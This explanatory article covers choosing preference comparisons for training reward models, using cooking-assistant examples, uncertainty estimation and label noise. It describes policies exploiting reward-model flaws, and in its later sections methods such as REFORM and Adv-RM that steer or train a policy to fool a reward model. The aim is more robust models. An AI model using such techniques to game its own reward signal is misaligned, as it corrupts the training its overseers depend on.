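# Choosing preference comparisons to improve reward models where they perform poorly

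## How reward models learn from comparisons and why the choice of comparisons matters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. They collect many such judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed much of its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to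 five seconds per choice, so an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

Judging two long answers about a drug interaction takes much longer than five seconds and may require a doctor. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give medical assistance as an example where each label can require expert knowledge and careful judgement. Developers can generate far more pairs of responses than they can afford to have people judge, so they must choose which pairs to pay for. Several research groups have proposed spending the money on comparisons where the reward model performs poorly.

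### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is a prompt with two responses, and its label records which response the labeller preferred. Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant whether rice that sat on the counter overnight is safe to eat after reheating. Response A is long and friendly and explains how to reheat the rice until it steams. Response B says in two sentences to throw the rice out, because bacteria in cooked rice can leave a toxin that heat does not destroy. A labeller who knows about the toxin picks B.

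To learn from that label, the reward model needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about the labeller. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the labeller prefers the first is

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂, called the margin, so scores of 3 and −1 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 99. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

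Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log p, where p is now the probability the model gave to the response the labeller chose. Here is the loss for the rice question at three margins.

| Margin in favour of A | Predicted chance that the labeller picks A | Loss if the labeller picks A | Loss if the labeller picks B |
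| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Suppose the reward model has learned to favour long, friendly answers and scores A at 3 and B at −1, a margin of 4. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 4.02, compared with about 0.02 if the labeller picks A. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. This is 0.98 when the labeller picks B and 0.018 when the labeller picks A, about 55 times less. So the model learns a lot from a label that contradicts a confident prediction and almost nothing from one that confirms it.

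(It teaches a lot even when the labeller slipped. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would bring the loss in the rice case down from 4.0 to about 2.7.)

### From scores to a policy

The policy is the model that the developer wants to improve, here the cooking assistant. In the usual two-stage method, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rarely let it chase the score alone. They maximise

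average score − β × (distance from the reference policy),

where the reference policy is usually the assistant as it stood before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how much that movement costs.

The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, warn that without it the policy may drift away and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. If long, friendly, wrong answers about food safety score well, training will produce more of them. An error on answers the policy never produces does no such harm. Christiano and colleagues gathered new comparisons from the agent's current behaviour throughout training, and reported that this kept the agent from exploiting flaws in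 the learned reward.

Many experiments on choosing comparisons replace the separate reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The trade-off above has an exact solution, in which each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π and π_ref are the response's probabilities under the policy and the reference. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The margin can then be calculated from the policy and reference probabilities, and training can minimise −log p by changing the policy directly. If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability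 of response B by 5 and lowered that of A by 10, both relative to the reference, the implicit margin in favour of B is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which gives B a predicted 82% chance of winning.

DPO also gives more weight to mistakes. Its update weights each comparison by the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong order, and when Rafailov and colleagues removed that weight, the language model could degenerate. A model trained with DPO has margins like any other reward model, so a rule that chooses comparisons by their margins can be used with DPO too. However, the reward model and the policy are now one network, so a label that corrects the reward model also changes the policy immediately. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a regularly revised textbook, reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons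 of the two methods. Developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler.

### The selection loop

According to Lambert, a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier AI model costs under one cent. The gap was smaller in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.67 for a human label on a pair of short summaries and $0.06 for one from GPT-4, excluding the cost of training the annotators. At the 2026 prices, $10,000 buys at most 10,000 human labels, perhaps only 1,000, or more than a million AI labels. The case for choosing comparisons carefully is therefore strongest when people, especially experts, do the labelling. Much of the research nevertheless uses an AI judge instead of people, because that makes experiments cheap to run and repeat.

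The common procedure, which machine learning researchers call active learning, goes like this:

1. Build a pool of unlabelled comparisons.
2. Score every comparison in the pool with a selection rule, a formula that ranks them by how useful a label would be. (The literature calls it an acquisition function.)
3. Send the top-ranked comparisons for labelling, as many as the budget for the round allows.
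4. Add the new labels to the old ones and retrain the model.
5. Repeat with the retrained model, whose scores, and so whose rankings, have changed.

A pool can be much larger than the budget. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues had 30 open-weight language models answer every prompt. This gives 435 possible pairs per prompt, and the pipeline sends one of them to the judge. Other pools come from existing data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered public comparisons from more than 40 sources, treated their labels as unverified, and ran eight rounds of selection and relabelling.

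Human labels arrive in batches, so in practice a team cannot retrain the reward model and choose new comparisons after every label. Lambert describes vendors who deliver weekly, typically under six-week contracts, so a team may have only a few chances to change which comparisons it requests. A rule that picks hundreds of comparisons at a time also has to avoid picking near-copies, which a simple ranking does not prevent.

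The baseline is to skip step 2 and draw comparisons from the pool at random. This takes almost no computation, and the sample has roughly the same mix of topics and styles as the pool. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cheap diversity". A selection rule has to improve on random selection enough to justify its extra computation, using the same number of labels. It is easy to give a rule extra labels by accident. Melikidze and colleagues count the responses that a judge must assess for each method. A random pair requires two, while pairing the best response with the worst requires all 30.

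A fair test also keeps the rest of the set-up the same. Oh and colleagues fixed the prompts, the starting policy, the method of generating responses and the amount of training when they compared their rule with random choice. Comparing against random choice matters because more sophisticated rules can do worse. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, and in some tasks this hurt performance.

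How well random selection works depends on the pool being sampled, though. A random sample of answers from 30 assorted models is very different from a random sample of the current policy's own answers.

### Three places to spend a label

Return to the cooking assistant, and give its developer 1,000 labels to spend. What should the selection rule look for?

One way to choose comparisons is to start from known mistakes. The developer tests the reward model on a gold set, a small collection of comparisons with carefully checked human labels, and finds that it scores the worse answer to the rice question higher. The developer then searches the pool for similar comparisons, such as questions about chicken thawing in the sink or a swollen tin of beans, each with a chatty, permissive answer and a curt, correct one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses this approach, retrieving comparisons similar to those its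 reward model misranks. The method can find confident mistakes because the gold labels provide outside evidence of them, but it cannot find kinds of mistakes that the gold set does not contain.

The developer can also look for comparisons with a large expected update, which requires no gold set. For each comparison in the pool, the developer calculates how much the model's parameters would change under either label, then averages the two changes, weighting each by the probability the model gives that label. The rice question scores poorly because the model gives a 98% chance to the label that would change almost nothing, so the large change from the other label gets little weight. A more promising candidate is a pair of lentil soup recipes, one a numbered list and the other a rambling story, to which the model gives nearly equal scores. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares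 lopsided pairings to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either. The paper adds that the two responses should also differ in substance. Two almost identical soup recipes would also get nearly equal scores, but a label on them would be of little use.

Finally, the developer could concentrate on responses that the policy will produce. After some training, the assistant gives long, friendly answers to nearly everything and no longer writes anything like the blunt response B. The developer has the current policy answer the rice question several times and pays for a comparison between two long, friendly answers, one saying to reheat the rice and the other to throw it away. The label then compares answers the assistant might actually give, and length and tone cannot explain which one was preferred. Lambert calls it an important assumption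 in the field that the best comparisons come from recent versions of the model in training, but concedes that the need for this "is not well documented".

Some comparisons would satisfy all three aims, but in this example each aim leads to a different choice. A developer looking for known mistakes would choose the chicken and the beans, one maximising expected updates would choose the soup recipes, and one following the policy would choose two friendly answers about rice that the policy wrote and that were not in the existing pool. The aims conflict most over confident mistakes, which searching from a gold set is meant to find but a rule based on the model's own probabilities tends to miss. Applying any of these rules round after round may also narrow the training data to the kind of comparison that rule favours.

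## What it means for a reward model to perform poorly

To collect labels where the reward model performs poorly, a developer first has to decide what counts as poor performance. The model may rank two responses in the wrong order, sometimes with high confidence, or rank them correctly but give them nearly equal scores. It may be wrong only about responses that the policy would never write. Sometimes the model only appears to be wrong because the label is incorrect. A selection rule that finds one of these problems can miss another.

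### Six comparisons from the cooking assistant

In the invented comparisons below, p is the reward model's probability that a labeller picks response A. The true preference is the share of a large panel of careful, well-informed cooks who would pick A. No real dataset includes the true preference, so the problems are hard to tell apart in practice.

| Question and responses | p | Label | True preference for A |
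| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rice left out overnight. A: reheat it (long, friendly). B: throw it out (blunt) | 0.98 | B | 3% |
| Lentil soup. A: numbered recipe. B: rambling story | 0.52 | A | 90% |
| Substitute for buttermilk. A: milk with lemon juice. B: plain milk | 0.45 | A | 85% |
| Garnish for the soup. A: coriander. B: parsley | 0.51 | B | 50% |
| Soft-boiled egg. A: 20 minutes. B: 6 minutes | 0.05 | A | 2% |
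| Roast potatoes. A: the word "crispy" 200 times. B: an ordinary recipe | 0.90 | B | 1% |

The model agrees with one of the six labels, the one for the soup. Judged against the panel, it is also right about the egg, where the labeller made a mistake. The garnish question doesn't count because it has no right order, so the model gets two out of five.

Accuracy, the share of pairs ranked in the right order, counts the buttermilk and rice mistakes equally. But the worse rice response scores 4 points higher than the better one, while the worse buttermilk response scores only 0.2 higher, and a few labels on similar questions could correct the order.

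The loss separates those two cases, since it is about 0.8 for the buttermilk and 4 for the rice. But the second-largest loss in the table, 3.0, is for the egg, where the model is right and the label is wrong. A developer who looks for mistakes by starting with the largest losses will therefore come to this bad label right after the model's worst mistake.

The reward model's loss of 2.3 on the potato comparison reflects a real error, but it matters only if the policy starts to write answers like A.

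Sorting the same six by uncertainty, meaning how close p is to one half, puts the garnish first, then the soup, the buttermilk, the potatoes and the egg, with the rice last.

### Error is known after labelling, uncertainty before

A selection rule has to rank comparisons before anyone labels them, so it cannot use the loss. The simplest substitute is the model's estimate of its chance of being wrong, which is 1 − p when the model favours A and p when it favours B. This is 48% for the soup and 2% for the rice.

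This is a better stand-in when the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that among all the comparisons where it gives one response an 80% chance, labellers pick that response about 80% of the time. Even with perfect calibration, though, p only predicts how many errors a group of comparisons contains. If a perfectly calibrated model gives one response a 98% chance in each of 100,000 comparisons, it is wrong on about 2,000 of them, but p can't be used to identify which ones.

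A reward model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on a particular topic. For example, it could be badly overconfident on food safety and underconfident on recipes, and the two errors could cancel out in the average.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares several ways of attaching an uncertainty estimate to a reward model's scores:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that all read the same frozen language model;
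- an ensemble of eight lightweight adaptations of the language model itself;
- a DPO-trained model run 20 times with different parts of its final representation switched off at random;
- a single linear layer with a Bayesian estimate of how well the data pin down its weights.

Each method gives each response a score with an interval around it. In the study, a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. If the friendly rice answer scored 3 ± 0.5 and the blunt one −1 ± 0.5, the prediction would be confident and false, which is the worst of the four combinations.

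To measure calibration, the researchers sorted predictions into bins by p and calculated the gap in each bin between the average p and the share of labels with the outcome p refers to. They then averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The average gap was below 0.1 for every method, for models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 62,000 comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset and tested on the RewardBench benchmark.

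That result is respectable, but it partly reflects how the researchers chose settings for each method. Before testing, they first excluded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation data. A model can also have low calibration error without learning anything about preferences. Because the study counts every pair in both orders, a model that predicted 0.5 for every pair would have a calibration error of exactly zero. The smaller models' predictions did cluster around 0.5.

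When small models did make confident predictions, they were slightly overconfident. Larger models were more accurate, but the study's combined score for accuracy and confidence improved less as size increased, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. As models grew, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident wrong ones decreased. This is discouraging for anyone looking for confident mistakes, because a bigger reward model makes fewer errors overall, but its uncertainty does not become a better guide to them at the same pace.

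No method of estimating uncertainty performed best across all model sizes and training sets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods built on a frozen language model did much better when that model was already fine-tuned for reward modelling. *RewardUQ* evaluates only the uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't show whether using better estimates to choose which comparisons to label produces a better reward model.

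### What more labels can fix

The soup and the garnish look almost identical to a rule that sees only p, at 0.52 and 0.51. Labels on soup recipes would teach the model something, while labels on coriander and parsley would go back and forth for ever. Writing q for the true preference, the average loss over many labellers splits into two parts:

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

H(q) is the entropy of the true preference, which measures how much labellers disagree. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the true split. More labels can reduce the divergence to zero but cannot reduce the entropy.

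| Comparison | Average loss | Disagreement among labellers | Reducible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lentil soup (q = 0.90, p = 0.52) | 0.662 | 0.325 | 0.337 |
| Garnish (q = 0.50, p = 0.51) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |

The average loss is higher on the garnish comparisons, but more labels there would barely improve the model. A developer who bought labels wherever the average loss was high would therefore buy these first.

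Nobody knows q in advance, so researchers estimate the split from the disagreement among several plausible reward models. Suppose one such model gives the numbered soup recipe a probability of 0.94 and another gives it 0.10. Their average is 0.52, but they cannot both be right, and a label would help decide between them. If both models give coriander 0.51, they agree that it is a coin toss. The formula that *RewardUQ* sets out for this case is

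H(Y | X) = I(Y; θ) + E[H(Y | X, θ)],

where Y is the label, X the comparison and θ the parameters of the reward model. The left side is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. I(Y; θ) is the part that comes from not knowing which parameters are right, and the last term is the uncertainty that would remain if we did know. For the soup, the total of 0.69 divides into 0.42 and 0.28, give or take rounding. For the garnish the first part is zero.

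A single ordinary reward model cannot make this division, because it has one set of parameters and returns one score per response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and also argues that hard labels degrade calibration, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference usually both enter the training data as "A is better". (The difference would show up with enough labels on the same comparison, but not with only one.) The paper suggests keeping the labeller's degree of confidence and training on that.

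Ensembles also have limits. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance of a score is about 71% of the variance itself, assuming the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The models can also share a fault. If all five were trained on data in which friendly answers usually won, they will all score reheating the rice highly and will barely disagree on the comparison that most needs a label.

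Whether an error is reducible also depends on the model's inputs. Some people love coriander and others say it tastes of soap, so a 50:50 split in preferences may come from two groups with firm opinions. A reward model given only the question and the answers can predict these preferences no better than chance, but one also given information about who was asking might get nearly every case right.

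*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives some idea of how errors can be divided into types. It describes an embedding model, which turns texts into points in space, trained so that people should agree with statements close to their own. Given something a person has written, the model predicts which of two other statements that person prefers. This is similar to a reward model's task, although the model is not a reward model. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort 913 of the model's errors.

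- In 61.0% the model had been misled by surface similarity, such as shared wording.
- In 20.5% the person's own text contained too little information to predict the preference.
- In 16.9% both statements broadly matched the person's views and differed only in some fine point of values.

More or better training might remove many errors from the largest group. According to the paper, no embedding model could help with the 20.5%. Those errors were concentrated where people wrote short comments. They made up 73% of the errors in an online consultation in Bowling Green, but 6% in surveys that asked for longer opinions. The remedy is to ask people to write more, and no choice of comparisons can substitute for that. The percentages rest on GPT-4o's judgement of each case and probably do not carry over to reward models.

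### When the label is the mistake

All of this assumes that the preference labels are correct. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in *When Data Is the Algorithm* by using an existing reward model, FsfairX, to score both responses in every pair from five public preference datasets. In four of the datasets, the response labelled as better scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a collection of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation.

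Djuhera and colleagues attribute most of the gap to mistakes in the data, and how the datasets were built gives this some support. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave two responses the same score, and the "better" one was then picked arbitrarily. For HelpSteer, the researchers made the pairs themselves by averaging human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a long-winded answer can get the higher average without being better.

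But a disagreement between a model and a label does not show which is wrong. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time, the checking model is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will then disagree on 22% of pairs, which is within the range the study found, and the model will be wrong in about three-fifths of those cases. FsfairX was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it is not an independent check on that dataset's labels, or on those of another dataset that contains much of UltraFeedback. A second reward model gave broadly similar distributions of score gaps on two of the datasets, but the two models may share a bias.

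Better evidence comes from changing the preference data and retraining. Djuhera and colleagues dropped the pairs in HelpSteer3, a newer set of human preferences, on which the reward model contradicted the label. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.72 points for one language model and 0.37 for another. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered the averages by 1.08 and 0.67 points, respectively. The effects are small, and dropping a pair may help because it was a near-tie rather than because its label was wrong.

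Liu and colleagues' checks for *Skywork-Reward-V2* rejected about 14 million public comparisons. They then swapped the winner and loser in rejected pairs and added them to the training data, which raised their best reward model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. If most of the original labels had been right, training on their opposites should have made the model worse, so I find it hard to explain this result unless many of them were backwards.

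Human labels are not automatically better, either. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators who also had written guidance for each comparison, a search engine and other tools improved it by 3.2 points. A labeller who has never heard of the toxin in rice may well prefer the friendly answer, and ten such labellers would agree with each other, so agreement doesn't prove that a label is right.

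### What an average score hides

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of comparisons with trusted labels. RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, became the standard benchmark. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores of 31 open reward models with their scores on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. Among the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress may have come from closely related models improving on one benchmark.

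RM-Bench, one of the newer benchmarks, varies the style of the responses separately from their content. In its easy comparisons the better answer also has the more elaborate presentation. In the hard ones the better answer is plainer than the worse one, much like the blunt advice to throw out the rice. These are some of the 2025 results, in per cent:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
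| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Guessing would score 50 on the hard split. Four of the nine earlier models scored lower, so they would have done better there with their scores reversed. Five models with higher RewardBench scores also did worse on the hard split than three with lower ones, the opposite of what anyone choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score would expect. The five had RewardBench scores between 93.1 and 95.1 and scored 42.1 to 54.0 on the hard split, while the three had RewardBench scores between 89.0 and 90.4 and scored 55.8 to 62.8. These eight models are related and too few to establish a rule.

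The embedding models that Blair and colleagues tested failed in the same way before any retraining. One, BGE-large, picked the statement a person preferred 59.2% of the time on ordinary data. Its accuracy fell to 6.3% on test cases the researchers wrote so that the statement with the right opinion used different words and the statement with the wrong opinion used the same words. In ordinary data, people who agree often use similar language, so a model can score fairly well by matching words. Reward models may rely on length and polish in the same way. Both often accompany good answers, so a test drawn from ordinary answers will not reveal that a model relies on them.

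The last model in the table shows that a reward model with 8 billion parameters and better data can do well on the hard split. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor in which the reward model must pick the best of several responses, the same model averaged 86.5 across categories. It scored 97.3 on safety but only 67.8 on judging whether a response follows precise instructions.

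## Finding and generating comparisons like those the model gets wrong

If a developer adds only the rice comparison to the training data, the reward model learns that one blunt answer about rice beats one friendly answer, but it may learn nothing about chicken or swollen tins. Developers therefore use known mistakes on a gold set to get more comparisons of the same kind, some by searching a pool and others by having a language model write them.

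### Searching the pool from known mistakes

Liu and colleagues searched. They started with about 80,000 comparisons from an earlier dataset and a pool of public ones. Language models first wrote a description of each comparison in the pool, covering the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what a user would want from a good answer and how to judge this particular pair. People then checked some comparisons under a strict protocol, and these became the gold set. Language models labelled others, which the researchers call silver data. Each round went as follows:

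1. Train a reward model on the silver data.
2. Test it on the gold set and keep the training checkpoint that is most accurate there.
3. For each gold comparison, record p, the probability the model gives to the response that people preferred, and use p to decide how many similar comparisons to fetch.
4. Fetch that many from the pool, using an embedding model to find the nearest ones.
5. Have a group of language models label each fetched comparison, with up to eight similar gold comparisons and their human labels in the prompt.
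6. Add these labels to the silver data and any new human labels to the gold set.

Eight rounds produced roughly a million comparisons. The number to fetch in step 3 is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

| p | Order | 8(1 − p) | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | wrong | not used | 8 |
| 0.55 | right | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | right | 0.8 | 1 |

The formula brings in eight comparisons for every mistake, whether the reward model gave the correct answer a 2% chance, as with rice, or 45%, as with buttermilk. Because k rounds up, a comparison that the model ranks correctly also brings in at least one, however confident the model is. Suppose a gold set has 1,000 comparisons and the model ranks 800 correctly, all with p above 0.875. The 200 mistakes bring in up to 1,600 comparisons and the other 800 bring in up to 800, so a third of the new data resembles comparisons the model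 already ranks correctly. That may be a useful safeguard against training only on hard cases.

The embedding covers the conversation and the written description, but not the two responses. A search from the rice question will therefore find other questions about food safety, whether or not they pair a chatty wrong answer with a curt right one. If the real fault is that the reward model scores long, friendly answers too highly, it will make the same mistake on questions about mortgages, which a search from the rice question is unlikely to find.

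Comparisons where neither response is clearly better are another problem. If the gold label on the garnish comparison is parsley and the model gives parsley a 49% probability, the formula counts this as a mistake and retrieves eight more comparisons like it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their search concentrates on near-ties and conflicting preferences. To limit this, their annotators worked first on objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded any they could not decide. The searches therefore start mostly from questions with checkable answers. They also cannot start from kinds of question that are missing from the gold set.

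Liu and colleagues also use the gold set twice, to find the errors and to pick the checkpoint. The training comparisons are similar to the gold comparisons the model gets wrong, and their labels come from prompts that contain many gold examples, so accuracy on the gold set should rise even if the model improves nowhere else. They also checked the model on a separate human-labelled set after each round, though the results did not affect the pipeline. The seven public benchmarks are better evidence, because the researchers removed any training comparison that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt.

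Human labeling was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. Lambert gives the going rate as a dollar or more.

### What the Skywork experiments isolate

Liu and colleagues tested the components on the first round only, because running all eight rounds again without one component would have taken too long. They took a random sample from the pool and varied how they curated it. Curation by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Putting similar gold examples into the language models' labelling prompt added 0.9 points.

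The last number is for the component that Liu and colleagues call "adaptive retrieval", which retrieves gold examples for the prompt in step 5. All the curated variants drew on the same random sample, so none of the three numbers measures the benefit of searching near mistakes. Neither the main text nor the appendices evaluate comparisons fetched from near mistakes against an equal number drawn at random.

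The closest thing is a record of average benchmark scores over the eight rounds, with different treatments of the accumulated comparisons.

| Treatment of the comparisons | Start | After round 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels kept | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and the reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

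Eight rounds of targeted comparisons added 2.2 points with their original labels and 8 to 10 points with human-guided labels. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better labels, and random comparisons with equally good labels might have done as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work could replace their search method with a rule that picks whichever comparisons would most reduce uncertainty about people's preferences.

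### Steering a language model towards a failure

A pool contains only responses that somebody has already collected. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) generates new ones with a method called REFORM. The method starts from a labelled comparison and looks for a new good response that the reward model scores below the original bad one, or a new bad response that the model scores above the original good one.

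To produce a good response with a low score, they take a language model trained to give good answers and let the reward model influence its wording. At each step they list the five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), score the unfinished response with each one added, and choose the token with the lowest value of

score − α × log(probability),

where α sets how much fluency counts. (The paper prints a plus sign here, which with a positive α would favour unlikely tokens. The minus sign matches its description.) Suppose the language model is about to answer the rice question, α is 0.5, and three of the five candidates are these:

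| Next token | Probability | Score so far | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throw | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.46 |
| Bin | 0.10 | −0.4 | 0.75 |
| thRow | 0.01 | −0.9 | 1.40 |

"Bin" is chosen because the reward model gives it a low score and a sensible assistant might still write it, whereas "thRow" scores even lower but is too improbable. Choosing this way until the end of the answer produces good advice in wording that the reward model scores badly.

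The scores of unfinished responses are approximations, because reward models learn from complete responses. The proper calculation would average the final score over every way the response might continue, which would take far too much computation.

To generate bad responses that get high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang train a second language model to give bad answers, using the same data with the labels swapped, and steer it towards high scores. They keep the responses that the reward model scores wrongly and turn each into a correctly labelled comparison. A steered good response is labelled as better than the original bad one, and a steered bad response as worse than the original good one. They then train a new reward model from scratch on both the old and new comparisons.

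They tested this on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, mainly with reward models built on Mistral 7B. They compared steering with two baselines for finding failures: random edits, and a method that prompts a strong language model to vary chosen attributes of a response. Both baselines could find bad responses with high scores but did poorly at finding good responses with low scores. Steering was much better at finding the latter, presumably because reward models differ in which good responses they give low scores to.

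To test robustness, the researchers had Llama-3 70B alter test responses by padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words, then measured how far each reward model's accuracy fell. On average, models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy than ordinary models and models trained with RRM, though capitalisation was an exception. RRM adds comparisons between a prompt's own response and responses to other prompts, and it needed eight times the original amount of data. In the version published at the ACL conference, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average gain in robustness of 35–45% across Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

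| Dataset | Original comparisons | With REFORM | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful-Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

The accuracies are for unaltered test responses. Each dataset has 512 test comparisons, so the drops amount to three and about nine extra mistakes, which could be due to chance. Policies trained with the new reward models wrote answers that were similarly readable and slightly less harmful.

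The training method made a much bigger difference. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the BeaverTails reward model on the new comparisons alone, its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations raised it only to 52.32%. Fine-tuning on only a few thousand corrected mistakes can therefore ruin a reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, which is a reason to mix labels collected this way with ordinary data.

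Pathmanathan and Huang's method produces examples of failures without explaining them, and they do not expect it to find every failure. Considering ten or more candidate tokens instead of five found more bad responses with high scores but made the text less readable.

### Starting from the comparisons the model fits best

REFORM starts from the 5% of training comparisons with the lowest loss, which the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margins, rather than from the model's visible mistakes. This seems counterintuitive, because a label that confirms a confident prediction teaches the model almost nothing.

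But the new comparisons have different margins from the ones they were made from. Suppose the good response in a training comparison scores 4 points above the bad one, so the loss is 0.02 and the gradient with respect to the margin is 0.018. Steering then produces another good response that scores half a point below the same bad one. On this new comparison, the loss is 0.97 and the gradient is 0.62, about 35 times larger.

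Pathmanathan and Huang's own reason for using low-loss examples is that earlier work on poisoned preference data, in which Pathmanathan took part, found that such examples strongly affect what a reward model learns. This is compatible with their tiny gradients, since the gradient only describes how training on a comparison would change the model now. The model may fit the comparison so well because it learned so much from it earlier.

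There is also a practical reason to avoid the highest losses, which the paper does not give. The egg comparison had the second-largest loss of the six cooking examples because the labeller slipped. Generating variants of it would multiply the slip. When the loss is very low, the label and the model agree, so the label is more likely to be right. (They could still both be wrong, if labeller and model share a weakness for friendly answers.)

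All the reported experiments use the lowest-loss 5%, so they don't test the argument for choosing it over a random 5%.

### Training a policy to attack the reward model

Steering works one token at a time. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a whole policy to fool a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a second reward model for comparison. The attacking policy earns

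target model's score − λ × second model's score,

provided that the target model scores its response above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Responses below that threshold earn a heavily reduced reward. The researchers set λ at 8, 10 or 12.

If the target model scores the roast potato answer that repeats "crispy" 200 times at 2 and the second model scores it at −1, the attacker's reward with λ = 10 is 12. An ordinary recipe that scores 1 with both models gives a reward of −9. The heavy weight on the second model matters because two reward models can disagree about an answer that both rate as good. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two scores equal weight in a simulated setting, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

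The researchers keep a response only if the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. They pair each response they keep with an ordinary answer that has an above-average score, and label the ordinary answer as the better one. They add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the training data, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

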